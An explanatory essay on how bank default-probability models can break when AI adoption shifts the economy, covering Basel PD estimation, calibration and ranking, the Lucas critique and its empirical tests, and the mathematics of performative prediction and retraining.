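# Risk models that break when AI deployment changes the economy they were fitted to

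## What a risk model assumes and how AI can change it

A risk model uses past data to estimate the chance or size of a loss. Banks use risk models to decide who gets a loan and at what price, and insurers use them to set premiums. The models are fitted to records of how people and firms behaved in the past, so a big enough change in the economy can make a model wrong even if its code stays the same. Widespread use of artificial intelligence (AI) may be such a change. An employer that automates its back office changes which of its staff can keep up their mortgage payments. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan changes the repayment data it will later use to judge the model. Consumer credit is a good place to study the problem because lenders have used these models for decades, regulators have written down how banks should build them, and missed payments are recorded.

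### How lenders build a default model

The central quantity is the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower stops repaying within a set period, usually a year. PD depends on how default is defined. Under the Basel Committee's *internal ratings-based (IRB) approach*, the part of the international bank capital rules that covers banks' own risk estimates, a borrower is in default once more than 90 days late on a material debt, or once the bank considers full repayment unlikely. National supervisors may extend the 90-day limit to as many as 180 days for some retail products.

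The modeller then needs old loans whose outcome is known. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter in the US deposit insurer's manual for examiners with text dating from March 2007, describes the procedure for credit cards. A sample normally holds at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly, and about 750 applicants whom the bank turned down. The rejected applicants have no repayment history with the bank, so the modeller has to assume how they would have behaved, a step that lenders call reject inference. The application and credit report may contain hundreds of items, and the modeller keeps a much smaller set that best separates good accounts from bad. Common choices include past repayment, current debt, occupation and time with the current employer.

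In its commonest form the model is a logistic regression:

PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the borrower's traits and the b's are weights. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the defaults and repayments in the sample most probable. Newer machine-learning methods allow more flexible formulas, but they learn from the same kind of table. *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2026) follows 91,563 US mortgages made in 2007 and 2008 to the end of 2020, with one row for each loan in each month. The table has about 4.15 million rows and 6,640 defaults. A model fitted to it learns about default only from those 6,640 events, all on loans made in two rather unusual years.

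Lenders use a cut-off on the score to decide who gets credit, and they use the PD to help set the interest rate. They also use the PD to calculate expected loss. *PDx* (2025), a paper on digital lending, gives the standard formula as PD times the amount outstanding at default times the share of that amount the lender fails to recover. On a loan of £200,000 with a PD of 0.3% and a 20% loss after default, the expected loss is £120 a year. Banks set aside provisions for expected losses and hold capital against losses beyond them. Banks with approval from OSFI, the Canadian supervisor, may use their own PD estimates to calculate their capital requirements (OSFI, 2026).

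The Basel Committee requires the risk estimates a bank gives its regulator to also play an essential role in approving credit, managing risk and allocating capital. This is a sensible guard against estimates produced only to satisfy the regulator, but it also means that one wrong probability of default (PD) can lead a bank to make the wrong loan, charge too little for it and hold too little capital against it.

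### What has to stay the same

All of these uses assume that the link between traits and default will persist. If five years in one job went with reliable repayment in the sample, the model will still count it in an applicant's favor next year. The FDIC says predictors should "ideally" keep a stable relationship with repayment, and warns that models lose predictive power as the economy and the population change. Economists call a more general form of this concern the Lucas critique, the argument that relationships estimated under one policy can break down once people adapt to another.

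The Basel rules try to manage this assumption by requiring historical data. A PD must be a long-run average of one-year default rates, drawn from at least five years of data that include good and bad years. Banks must base their estimates on experience and also show that the conditions behind the data are relevant to "current and foreseeable conditions". These requirements conflict when the foreseeable conditions have no precedent in the bank's records. The rules then require a margin of conservatism, which must be larger where the data are weaker. The Basel Committee gave the same answer in 2022 when banks asked about climate risk. The rules leave the size of the margin to judgement for a kind of shock that no bank has yet recorded.

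The mix of borrowers can change without breaking the assumption, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, a bank opens a new sales channel and attracts younger applicants with thinner credit files. Its overall default rate rises, but each applicant's PD may still be right, though it may be wrong if the sample held few people like the new arrivals. Concept drift is more serious because it does break the assumption. The same traits come to imply a different chance of default, so the model's weights are out of date.

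Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a way to test why a model appears to separate good borrowers from bad less well than before. The cause could be a change in the mix of loans or a change in the link between borrower traits and default. The analyst first checks that the drop is more than sampling noise. The analyst then reweights the old loans to match today's mix of products, and then today's mix of borrower traits, and recalculates how well the model would have done on them. If the reweighted result falls to today's level, the change in mix explains the decline. Any remaining gap may reflect a change in the link. Wang tested the method only on simulated data, but the logic is sound and lenders already have the data it needs.

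### Calibration and ranking

A model can also rank borrowers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed loss rates, so about 2% of borrowers with a PD of 2% should default. It makes sense only for groups, because a single borrower either defaults or does not. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) accordingly defines the default rate as a realised figure for a collection of borrowers. Ranking is the model's ordering of cases from safest to riskiest. A lender with a fixed number of loans to make could manage with good ranking alone, but one that has to set prices, provisions and capital also needs calibration.

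Credit models' rankings of borrowers have held up much better than their predictions of default rates. Glennon, Kiefer and colleagues (2007), in *Development and Validation of Credit-Scoring Models*, built models on US bank-card data and found that standard methods ranked borrowers robustly into the near future but were likely to fail at predicting actual default rates. FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit scores, says its scores rank borrowers by risk and were never meant to give a fixed default rate. The default rate at a given score moved a good deal during and after the pandemic. FICO adds that the ranking holds "over time and across different economic cycles". The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but the other evidence broadly supports it.

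The most detailed recent test supports the same conclusion. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on 134,804 loans that the online lender LendingClub made in 2013, then applied them to 293,057 loans from 2016. They measured ranking by the chance that a random defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a random non-defaulter, so random guessing would score 0.5. The strongest model ranked borrowers weakly but did not deteriorate, scoring 0.652 on 2013 loans it had not seen and 0.659 on the 2016 loans. However, the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%, and predicted rates missed observed ones by seven to eight percentage points on average. Shifting every prediction upward by the same amount removed most of the error, but Shoeibi and colleagues calculated that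 amount from the 2016 outcomes, which no lender would have had in time.

Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the cause of the rise in the default rate cannot be identified from these data. The public file keeps only loans whose outcome was settled by some undocumented date, so the 2016 group may contain too many loans that ended early, including defaults.

A model's ranking of borrowers can plausibly survive an ordinary recession, because a recession tends to raise risk across the board and the people at the bottom of the ranking already had the least secure incomes. The next shock may not preserve that ranking. Hurlin and Pérignon (2026), in *The Safe-Tail Paradox*, report that the borrowers whom scoring models class as safest are the most exposed to AI-related income risk.

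### An invented example

Suppose a lender has two groups of borrowers, salaried office staff and manual workers. All numbers in this example are made up. A borrower's probability of default (PD) is the probability that they lose their job and default, plus the probability that they keep their job and default.

| Group | Lose job in a year | Default after job loss | Default otherwise | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
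| Salaried, before AI | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Salaried, after AI | 6% | 20% | 0.1% | 1.29% |
| Manual, before and after | 5% | 15% | 0.3% | 1.04% |

The salaried group's initial PD is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.30%. Then employers automate office work. Three times as many salaried staff lose their jobs, and each is twice as likely to default because others with the same skills are looking for work at the same time. The PD rises to 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.94 × 0.001, or about 1.29%. The model's estimate is still 0.30%, so its calibration is off by a factor of more than four. Its ranking is also wrong, because the salaried group, once much safer, is now the riskier one.

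The ranking reversed only because both rates rose. If job loss had risen to 6% while default after job loss stayed at 10%, the salaried PD would be 0.69%. If job loss had stayed at 2% while default after job loss rose to 20%, it would be 0.50%. In either case the model would be badly calibrated, but the salaried group would still be safer. Whether a lender's ranking holds therefore depends on how quickly people find comparable work and how long their savings last, as well as on how many lose their jobs.

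The model fails because the link between borrowers' recorded traits and default has changed. The same people, with the same occupations and salaries on file, now default more often. If the lender had instead taken on more manual workers, raising their share of the book from half to 80%, the overall default rate would have risen from 0.67% to 0.89%, but both PDs would still have been correct.

The obvious repair is to scale every PD by the same factor. With the two groups equal in number, the lender expected 0.67% of its borrowers to default and sees 1.16%, so it multiplies every PD by 1.75. The salaried PD becomes 0.52%, less than half the true figure, and the manual PD becomes 1.81%, although 1.04% is still correct. The total now matches, but manual workers are paying for the salaried workers' risk. Tasche (2025) makes the general point in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*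 that there can be more than one way to transform a set of PDs to match a new overall default rate, and that choosing among them requires an assumption about how the population has changed. The uniform shift worked tolerably for LendingClub because the ranking of its borrowers by risk had held.

Long averages would be slow to reflect a rise in defaults. If the salaried group had defaulted at 0.30% for five years and then at 1.29% for one, a simple six-year average would be 0.46%.

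### Outside shift, deployment feedback and crowding

The lender in the example need not own any AI, and its scorecard could be thirty years old. Its model failed because of an outside shift, a change in the data that the model's own use did not cause. Competitors can cause such a shift, as employers can. For example, a translation agency that loses its clients to an AI service may stop repaying its bank. The problem is awkward to govern because the party whose model fails need not be the party that deployed the AI. The employer bears none of the bank's loss and has no reason to warn it, and the bank's own checks would find nothing wrong with the code or the inputs. The Bank of England plans to work through an AI shock and may add a surge in household and company defaults to its tests of lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026). *Canaries in the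 column?* (2026), a post on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground, reports that advertised vacancies in the UK fell furthest in the occupations most exposed to AI, a correlation across 26 occupations.

Deployment feedback is a change in the data caused by the lender acting on the model's predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the standard case, in which a model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a high interest rate to compensate, and the extra cost pushes the applicant into default. This error is especially hard to notice because the prediction comes true. Conversely, if a bank offers early help to customers with high PDs and the help works, the model will appear to have overestimated their risk. Fybish and Susnjak also describe feedback through selection, where later data contain only the loans that the lender approved.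 If a model wrongly rejects a whole class of people, the lender never collects the data that would show the mistake.

Performative prediction is the mathematical study of models whose deployment changes the data they predict. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that predicting default for a given interest rate might solve the pricing problem. They think it is harder to fix the problem of borrowers adapting to the model. Borrowers who learn what the model rewards may change their payment patterns to suit it, and the old correlations then stop holding.

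This problem predates AI, because old loan files already reflect earlier lending decisions. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) examines a default model that had no access to borrowers' incomes and wrongly classified some high earners as safe. The main reason was their interest rate, which counted nearly four times as much as the next input. Human underwriters had given high earners who later defaulted a median rate of 14.49%, compared with 15.31% for low earners who later defaulted, and the model treated the lower rate as a sign of safety. Its predictions therefore reflected the underwriters' opinions as well as the borrowers' behaviour. AI may spread such opinions faster and more widely, since one model can apply the same opinion to every applicant.

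Crowding means many institutions acting on similar models at once. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) lists model uniformity among the features of AI that could amplify financial risk. In lending, one bank that stops refinancing a certain kind of borrower may do little harm, because the borrower can go elsewhere. But if every bank's model leads it to stop refinancing the same borrowers in the same month, they have nowhere else to go, and people who would have refinanced may default. No single bank caused that outcome, and testing any one bank's model in isolation would probably miss it. *Inteligencia artificial y estabilidad financiera* (Gambacorta, 2026) separates this sort of herding inside finance from shocks that reach lenders through the labour market. The distinction is useful, even though the other banks' behaviour also looks much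 like an external shock to a single bank.

The three can look alike in loan records. A rise in defaults among salaried borrowers might come from layoffs, from the lender's own pricing, or from a general withdrawal of credit, and Wang's reweighting would leave all of them in the same unexplained remainder. The right response depends on the cause. Retraining, which means fitting the model again on data gathered since it was deployed, can adapt the model to an outside shift once the economy has settled. Under deployment feedback, however, the retrained model changes the data again once it is deployed.

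## The Lucas critique and its limits

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why a relationship that fits past data can fail when conditions change. He was criticising the large statistical models that governments then used to choose economic policy, but his argument applies to any model whose coefficients summarise people's choices. That includes default models, since a borrower's repayment record depends partly on choices about saving, borrowing and work.

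### The argument

Economists at the time wrote the next period's economy as a function of the current one:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y stands for outcomes such as output and prices, x for policy, ε for random shocks and θ for fixed coefficients. To evaluate a policy, they estimated θ from past data, put the proposed taxes or spending into x, and calculated y. This works only if θ stays the same when x changes.

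Lucas argued that a model's estimated coefficients, θ, generally would not stay the same when policy changed. The coefficients come from the decisions of households and firms, which depend on expectations. A household deciding how much to spend has to estimate its future income, and a firm deciding whether to buy a machine has to estimate future prices and taxes. These expectations depend on the policy in force, at least once people have had time to notice it. A new policy therefore changes expectations, and with them the decisions that produced θ. An economist who holds θ fixed is assuming that people's expectations will not adjust to the new policy.

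The resulting error can be large. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The best estimates of the day treated every credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end next year has an extra reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that lasts a year on average and then disappears for about five. By his figures, switching it on raises the capital firms want about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted, though he thought a model with realistic delays would give a somewhat smaller ratio.

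### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. The models Lucas criticized implied that a government could have permanently higher output if it accepted permanently higher inflation. Lucas showed how the curve could fit the data well even if no such permanent trade-off existed.

Suppose that sellers work in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of their own product but cannot yet see the general price level. If their price rises unexpectedly, demand for their product may have grown, in which case they should produce more. Or all prices may be rising, in which case they should not. They have to guess. Let τ² be the variance of price differences between markets, and σ² the variance of surprises in the general price level. The seller's best guess is that a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the surprise comes from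 their own market. If β measures how strongly sellers respond to a rise in their relative price, averaging over all markets gives:

output above trend = k × (inflation − π), where k = β × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The symbol π is average inflation under the current policy, which is also the inflation that sellers expect.

An economist who plots output against inflation will find a straight line with slope k and intercept −kπ, where π is average inflation. Both numbers depend on policy, because the government's choices determine π and affect how erratic prices are, which in turn affects k. As long as those choices stay the same, the line looks like a fixed feature of the economy.

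Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1, τ² and σ² are equal, and average inflation is 2%. The slope is then 0.5, and a year of 5% inflation comes with output 1.5% above trend. If the government tries to repeat this by having 5% inflation every year, sellers come to expect it, and output returns to trend while inflation stays at 5%. If the new policy is also more erratic, so that σ² triples, the slope falls to 0.25, because sellers now attribute most price surprises to general inflation.

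Adding past inflation to the regression does not fix it. If inflation persists from one period to the next with coefficient ρ, the fitted coefficients on current and past inflation add up to k(1 − ρ). An economist would normally read that sum as a lasting trade-off between inflation and output, even though this economy has no such trade-off.

### Models built on deeper parameters

Lucas proposed describing policy as a rule with its own parameters, λ, and estimating how behaviour depends on the rule. The fixed θ becomes a function, θ(λ). To find that function, economists look for quantities that policy doesn't change, called deep parameters, such as how impatient people are and how much output a firm gets from its workers and machines. In the Phillips curve example, the deep parameters are β and τ². An economist who knows them can calculate the new slope and intercept for any π and σ² before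 the new policy has produced any data. Economists call models built on deep parameters structural, and many central banks now use one type, dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models.

The remedy works only if people understand the new rule. Lucas thought economists had some hope of predicting how people would respond to a change that the authorities announced and explained, but that no model, present or future, could predict their response to a series of improvised and unannounced decisions.

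The deep parameters may move too. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2007) fitted a DSGE model to 184 quarters of US data and let its parameters drift. In the estimates, prices and wages were less rigid when inflation was higher. This makes sense if firms reprice more often when an out-of-date price costs them more, but then rigidity is a choice that responds to policy. The estimates are imprecise, and they assume that economic shocks stayed the same size, so some of the apparent drift could be a change in the shocks.

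Their remarks on technology matter more for AI. Most DSGE models hold fixed the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez call this untenable when technological change is "purposeful", since firms develop new technologies in response to what labour and capital cost. Firms adopt AI partly to do work that they now pay people to do, so AI adoption should change this percentage. The two economists also quote Leonid Hurwicz, who held that what counts as structure depends on which changes one has in mind. A parameter that is safe to rely on when the central bank changes its interest-rate policy may be unsafe when firms change how they produce.

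### Looking for the predicted instability

Lucas's argument establishes that coefficients can move, but not how far. Sergi recounts in *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* that Lucas and his fellow economist Thomas Sargent accepted in 1979 that whether a given model is structural is an empirical question. A test began in the United States that October, when the Federal Reserve changed how it ran monetary policy and, under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, became much tougher on inflation. By Lucas's argument, models that predicted inflation and output only from past inflation and output should then have broken down.

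Estimated economic relationships often did not shift when policy changed. In an early test that Sergi describes, the economist Olivier Blanchard found that the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates had shifted after 1979 but that the Phillips curve had not.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared the two kinds of model on US data from 1966 to 1997. Their backward-looking model predicted inflation and output from past values. Their forward-looking models, a kind that economists had designed to survive changes of policy, used people's expectations and came from theories of how households and firms make the best of their circumstances. They tested whether the coefficients changed in 1979, 1982 and 1987, when the Fed changed its methods or its chairman. They rejected stability for the forward-looking models but not for the backward-looking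 model, whose lowest p-value was 0.19. A perfectly stable model would look at least that unstable about one time in five.

This result counts against structural models, but it needs some qualification. The simplest forward-looking model was a poor example of them, since its predictions of inflation were negatively correlated with actual inflation even in the years used to fit it. And when Estrella and Fuhrer used the data to choose the date of the break, they found some instability in the backward-looking model as well, with a p-value of about 0.02.

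Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, tried to explain how the critique could be right when tests found so little evidence for it. He simulated economies in which people looked ahead and knew the central bank's rule, so the critique held by construction. Each simulated history had 30 years under an early estimate of the Fed's rule and 30 years under a later one. He then fitted a backward-looking model and applied a standard test for a change in its coefficients. The test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Over 5,000 histories for each combination of economy and rules, it typically detected the change about 6% of the time, and no more than 16% for any combination. The coefficients had moved only a little, so the weakness of the test was not the whole explanation.

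However, Rudebusch left changes in the constant terms out of his exercise. In the Phillips curve example above, a higher inflation target changes only the constant, so he may have excluded a large part of what worried Lucas.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, attributed the earlier finding of stability in US data to a flaw in the usual test. The test assumes that a model's random errors stay the same size, but a change of policy alters their size as well as the model's coefficients. Correcting for this made the test about five times as likely to detect the change in simulated data, and overturned the earlier finding in the actual data. But their main simulation used a drastic change, from a central bank that reacted too weakly to inflation to keep expectations anchored to one that reacted strongly enough. The correction made less difference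 with a milder change.

These economists disagree about the size of the effect Lucas described, not about his logic. The evidence suggests that old coefficients may stay roughly right after a modest change in policy, which is some comfort to a lender, but it is a much weaker guide to large changes. Estrella and Fuhrer warn that stability through past shifts does not ensure stability through future ones, and rapid automation of office work would be a shift of that kind.

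### Hendry's objection

In *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (2000), the British econometrician David Hendry argues that forecasts fail because of large, unanticipated shifts in what he calls deterministic factors, such as the average level around which a variable moves. He agrees that models sometimes break down but thinks economists have blamed the wrong cause.

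A simple lending model shows why averages matter so much. Suppose a lender predicts default as the average default rate plus b times the difference between a borrower's debt and the average debt. If the true b changes, the lender becomes too optimistic about some borrowers and too pessimistic about others, and the errors roughly cancel over the whole loan book. If the average default rate jumps, every prediction is too low, so the errors add up. The LendingClub loans described earlier look like the second case, since one uniform correction removed most of the error. Estrella and Fuhrer found a similar pattern in their tests, where the instability in their simplest forward-looking model came entirely from its constant terms.

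Still, the two explanations overlap. The constant in the Phillips curve is −kπ, so a new inflation policy shifts it. A forecaster would see the kind of shift Hendry describes, with the cause Lucas describes. Only Hendry's explanation applies when an average moves for reasons unrelated to anyone's expectations, as it might after a new technology arrives. In that case, a better account of expectations would not have prevented the forecast from failing.

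Hendry recommends forecasting rules that recover quickly after a shift. Lucas describes one that forecasters already used in the 1970s. If their recent predictions had been too high, they lowered the model's constant by the average miss. Lucas had no objection to this for forecasting the next few quarters, where he says his critique matters only occasionally, but he objected to using the same models to compare policies. Lenders can adjust their PDs in a similar way, but it takes a year to find out whether a one-year PD was right, so the correction comes late.

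Hendry adds that a model whose forecasts have failed may still be useful for analysing policy. A lender's model might badly underestimate total defaults but still correctly predict how much a lower monthly payment would reduce them.

### How far the argument applies to AI

When an employer replaces clerks with software, the change in technology can break a bank's default model even if nobody's expectations change. Lucas treats this case separately, noting that coefficients can drift for reasons other than changing expectations, such as technological change. A lender hit by AI layoffs may therefore be facing ordinary structural change, as a bank in a mining town does when the mine closes.

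Lucas's argument applies when people see a change coming and act on it. It covers any change in the things people need to forecast, whether or not a government causes it. An office worker with a mortgage needs to forecast how fast employers will automate. She might save more, learn a different trade, or put off buying another house. Her colleague might take out a large loan while he still has a payslip to show the bank. The bank might shorten its loans or stop refinancing people in their line of work. All of these responses change the link between a borrower's recorded traits and the chance of default.

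The invented lender from the previous section shows how much this matters. Once AI had tripled job loss among its salaried borrowers, their PD was 0.69% if 10% of those who lost their jobs defaulted and 1.29% if 20% did. Heavy borrowing, or banks refusing to refinance, would push the PD towards the higher figure. If workers saw the layoffs coming and saved, so that only 5% defaulted, the PD would be 0.39%. The number of layoffs is the same in all three cases. Lucas's argument gives the lender good reason to doubt the old 10%, but no way to tell whether the true figure will be higher or lower.

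Timing may sometimes help researchers tell adaptation from ordinary structural change, because expectations can affect behaviour before anyone loses work. If office workers in secure jobs begin to save or borrow much more than similar people used to, their own layoffs cannot be the reason. A rise in defaults that begins only after layoffs is harder to interpret, because savings and lending terms may have changed in the meantime.

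The structural remedy looks difficult here because it requires a rule that people understand, and employers have announced no rule for how fast they will adopt AI. Lucas met a similar obstacle with a US investment tax credit introduced in 1962. To measure its effect properly, he would have had to work out what firms expected the government to do next, and he thought the policy's novelty made this difficult or perhaps impossible. Estimating how borrowers respond to different rates of automation would normally require data from periods with different rates, but lenders have no earlier period of widespread AI use to compare with this one.

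Deployment feedback fits the critique more closely, because the lender sets the rule and borrowers adapt to it. Economists have applied the critique to the default models that mortgage lenders used before 2008. The theory of performative prediction describes the same feedback mathematically.

### Transformers trained on simulated economies

The models that Lucas criticised were mostly linear and had few coefficients. A modern neural network is far more flexible, and it might learn enough about how an economy works to predict outcomes under a policy that was not in its training data. In the blog post *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, arpitrage and Imas tested this on a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They trained it on data simulated from a New Keynesian model, a standard structural model of output, inflation and interest rates, and then tested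 it on policy settings they had excluded from training.

The transformer followed the simulated economy closely over 50 periods, with an average squared error about a tenth of that of an older kind of linear model. It was worse at predicting the effect of a single shock. It usually got the initial direction right, but then its predictions oscillated too much and sometimes changed sign. It also had a large advantage, because arpitrage and Imas had given it each economy's parameters and the shocks themselves. In a second experiment they gave it only output, inflation and interest rates, and it beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden conditions from observed data. They conclude that transformers weaken the critique in practice, at least for "nearby" policies, but don't abolish it.

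A stricter test from July 2026 shows how much depends on the new policy being "nearby". Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained networks, including a transformer, on economies under one policy and tested them under another. Under the training policy, their normalised error was between about 0.004 and 0.08. When the government in one simple economy switched to higher and more persistent spending, the transformer's error was 2.91, compared with 0.69 for a plain linear model. When the central bank in a New Keynesian economy began to react twice as strongly to inflation, the transformer's error was only 0.19.

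Xu argues that the results differed because the spending policy moved the economy into conditions absent from the training data, while the tougher central bank kept it close to familiar ones. Three further economies support this. In one, more generous unemployment benefits raised the normal level of unemployment. In all three, the networks' errors under the new policy were 3.3 or more. The blog experiment may have gone well partly because it used a New Keynesian economy, where Xu found that a change of policy did little harm even to a network trained under a single policy.

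Xu then trained the same kind of transformer on the same number of examples, but drew them from a wide range of policies and shocks. Its error in the spending case fell from 2.91 to 0.30. The wider data included policies like the one in the test, as Xu acknowledges, so the transformer learned from relevant examples rather than working out an unfamiliar case. Xu could produce those examples by running the true model of each economy. A lender has only one history to learn from. It could simulate borrowers in a heavily automated economy, but only with a structural model that already assumes how people and firms will respond.

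## The mathematics of models that change their own data

Lucas's argument explains why a lender's model may fail once borrowers adapt to it, but not what happens when the lender retrains and deploys the new model, which changes the data again. Repeated retraining might settle on a model that works, or each new model might change borrowers' behaviour enough that the lender has to retrain again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave conditions under which retraining settles, and started the field of the same name.

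### Stable and optimal models

Let θ be a model's parameters, such as the weights in a default model. Most machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whatever θ is. Perdomo and colleagues replace that fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that would arise if someone deployed model θ and acted on its predictions. For a lender, the data are borrowers' traits and whether they repay. Both can change with θ, because θ affects who gets a loan and at what price.

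A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how far wrong model θ is about case z. The performative risk, or deployment risk, is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases. In historical risk they determine only the predictions, since the cases come from before anyone used the model. A lender can therefore calculate the historical risk of any model from one old data set, but to calculate deployment risk it has to deploy the model or already know D.

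A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces. If a lender deploys a stable model, collects the new data and retrains, it gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest deployment risk of any model.

A stable model need not be optimal, because stability compares models only on the data that result from deploying the stable model. Another model might do worse on those data but, once deployed, lead to different data on which it does better. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this also makes optimality much harder to verify. A lender can check stability by retraining once and seeing whether the model changes, but to check optimality it would have to know how every alternative would perform after its own deployment.

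### A lender that raises its own default rate

Take the familiar case of a lender whose higher interest rates push some borrowers into default. Suppose it predicts one default rate for a whole group and, with invented numbers:

actual default rate = 2% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The lender starts by predicting 0%, and 2% of borrowers default. It retrains, predicts 2% and raises its interest rate, and 3% default. In the next rounds the default rate is 3.5% and then 3.75%, and it approaches 4%. At 4% the prediction is right, since 2% plus half of 4% is 4%, and retraining no longer changes it.

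Half of the defaults at 4% happen only because of the interest rate the prediction led to. A model can therefore be well calibrated after deployment even though it doubles the default rate.

With a multiplier of 1.2 instead of 0.5, the predicted default rates are 2%, 4.4%, 7.3%, 10.7%, and they keep rising. No default rate below 100% is stable. A real lender would presumably stop making the loans long before the rate got that high.

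Whether the 4% model is also optimal depends on the loss function. If the loss is the squared gap between the group's predicted and actual default rates, the stable and optimal models coincide, because the gap is zero only at 4%. A modeller might equally use the squared error on each loan, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The 4% model is still stable, but the average error is 0.02 + 0.46 × the predicted rate, which is lowest when the lender predicts no defaults. That prediction is too low, since 2% of borrowers will default, but it makes loans cheaper and produces half as many defaults as the 4% model, which lowers the average error from 0.038 to 0.020.

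In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the optimal model exaggerates. Each case has a trait x, which is either +1 or −1, and an outcome like a biased coin flip. The model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θx. The actual chance is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ is the trait's real influence and ε is the strength of the feedback. With squared error on each flip, the results are:

stable θ = μ / (1 − ε)

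optimal θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)

If μ is 0.1, ε is 0.2 and x is +1, the stable model predicts a 62.5% chance of heads, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, but heads comes up only 63.3% of the time. It still has the lower average error, 0.2333 against 0.2344, because its exaggerated predictions push the outcomes further from 50–50, which makes them easier to predict. A lender that judged its models only by their accuracy after deployment could likewise come to prefer one that makes its riskiest borrowers riskier. In this theory, "optimal" means only that the loss is as low as possible, so whether an optimal model is desirable depends on the loss function the lender chose.

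### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε, β and γ measure sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity.

Sensitivity, ε, is the furthest the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Lenders with similar models should therefore see similar borrowers. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the cases in one set would have to move to turn it into the other.

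Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. Retraining uses that slope to find the best model, so if β is small, a slight change in the data can only slightly change the correction to the model.

Strong convexity means that the loss, plotted against the parameters, curves upward everywhere by at least γ, like a bowl. A small tilt moves the lowest point of a bowl only a little, whereas it could move the lowest point of a flat-bottomed trough from one end to the other.

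When the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the lending example, ε is 0.5, and the distance to 4% halves each round.

Convergence may still be too slow to help a lender. Each round takes at least a year if the lender predicts one-year defaults. With a multiplier of 0.9, the stable default rate would be 20%, but after ten rounds the lender would be predicting only 13%.

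Retraining can fail if any one of the theorem's conditions does not hold. Without strong convexity, it can alternate between two models forever, however weak the feedback. This matters for credit because the usual loss for logistic regression, the most common type of model for predicting default, is convex but not strongly convex. Perdomo and colleagues make it strongly convex by adding a penalty on large weights.

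Retraining can also fail because the response to a prediction is abrupt. One of their examples, put in lending terms, has a bank that rescues every borrower whose predicted risk of default is at least 50%. The rescue always works, and everyone else defaults. If the bank predicts default, nobody defaults, so it retrains and predicts repayment. Then everybody defaults, so it predicts default again. No stable model exists, but the optimal model predicts exactly 50% for everyone. The bank then rescues every borrower, and its predictions are 50 percentage points too high.

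Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when feedback is weak. The distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how much the loss can change as the data change. This bound is useful when ε is very small, but in the lending example with squared error on each loan it is 50 percentage points, which is too large to be informative about a default rate of a few percent.

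Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that retrains its model, using the traits and repayment records of 18,357 real people from a public credit data set. They assumed that applicants would alter three traits, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk, and that the alterations would not affect who repaid. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants altered their traits only slightly, and diverged when they altered them a lot. A gentler form of retraining, which adjusts the weights a little each round, also settled under weak feedback, even though none of the simulated settings met the theorem's condition for it. A lender that fails the condition may therefore still be safe.

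### Feedback and outside shifts together

The distribution map D(θ) assigns a model the same data distribution whenever the lender deploys it. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic theory also assumes the population responds to each model as if it were the first. But borrowers who default under one model still have the default on their credit files when the lender deploys the next. D(θ) also cannot represent changes that happen regardless of the lender's predictions, such as an employer replacing its clerks with software.

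Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, deal with this last omission by splitting the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that does not. In round t the data are:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Here D(θ) is the distribution map as before, and Pₜ is a distribution that can change from round to round for outside reasons. The weight αₜ is the share of the data drawn from Pₜ. If αₜ is 0, all change in the data comes from deployment feedback, as in the original theory, and if it is 1, all change comes from outside shift.

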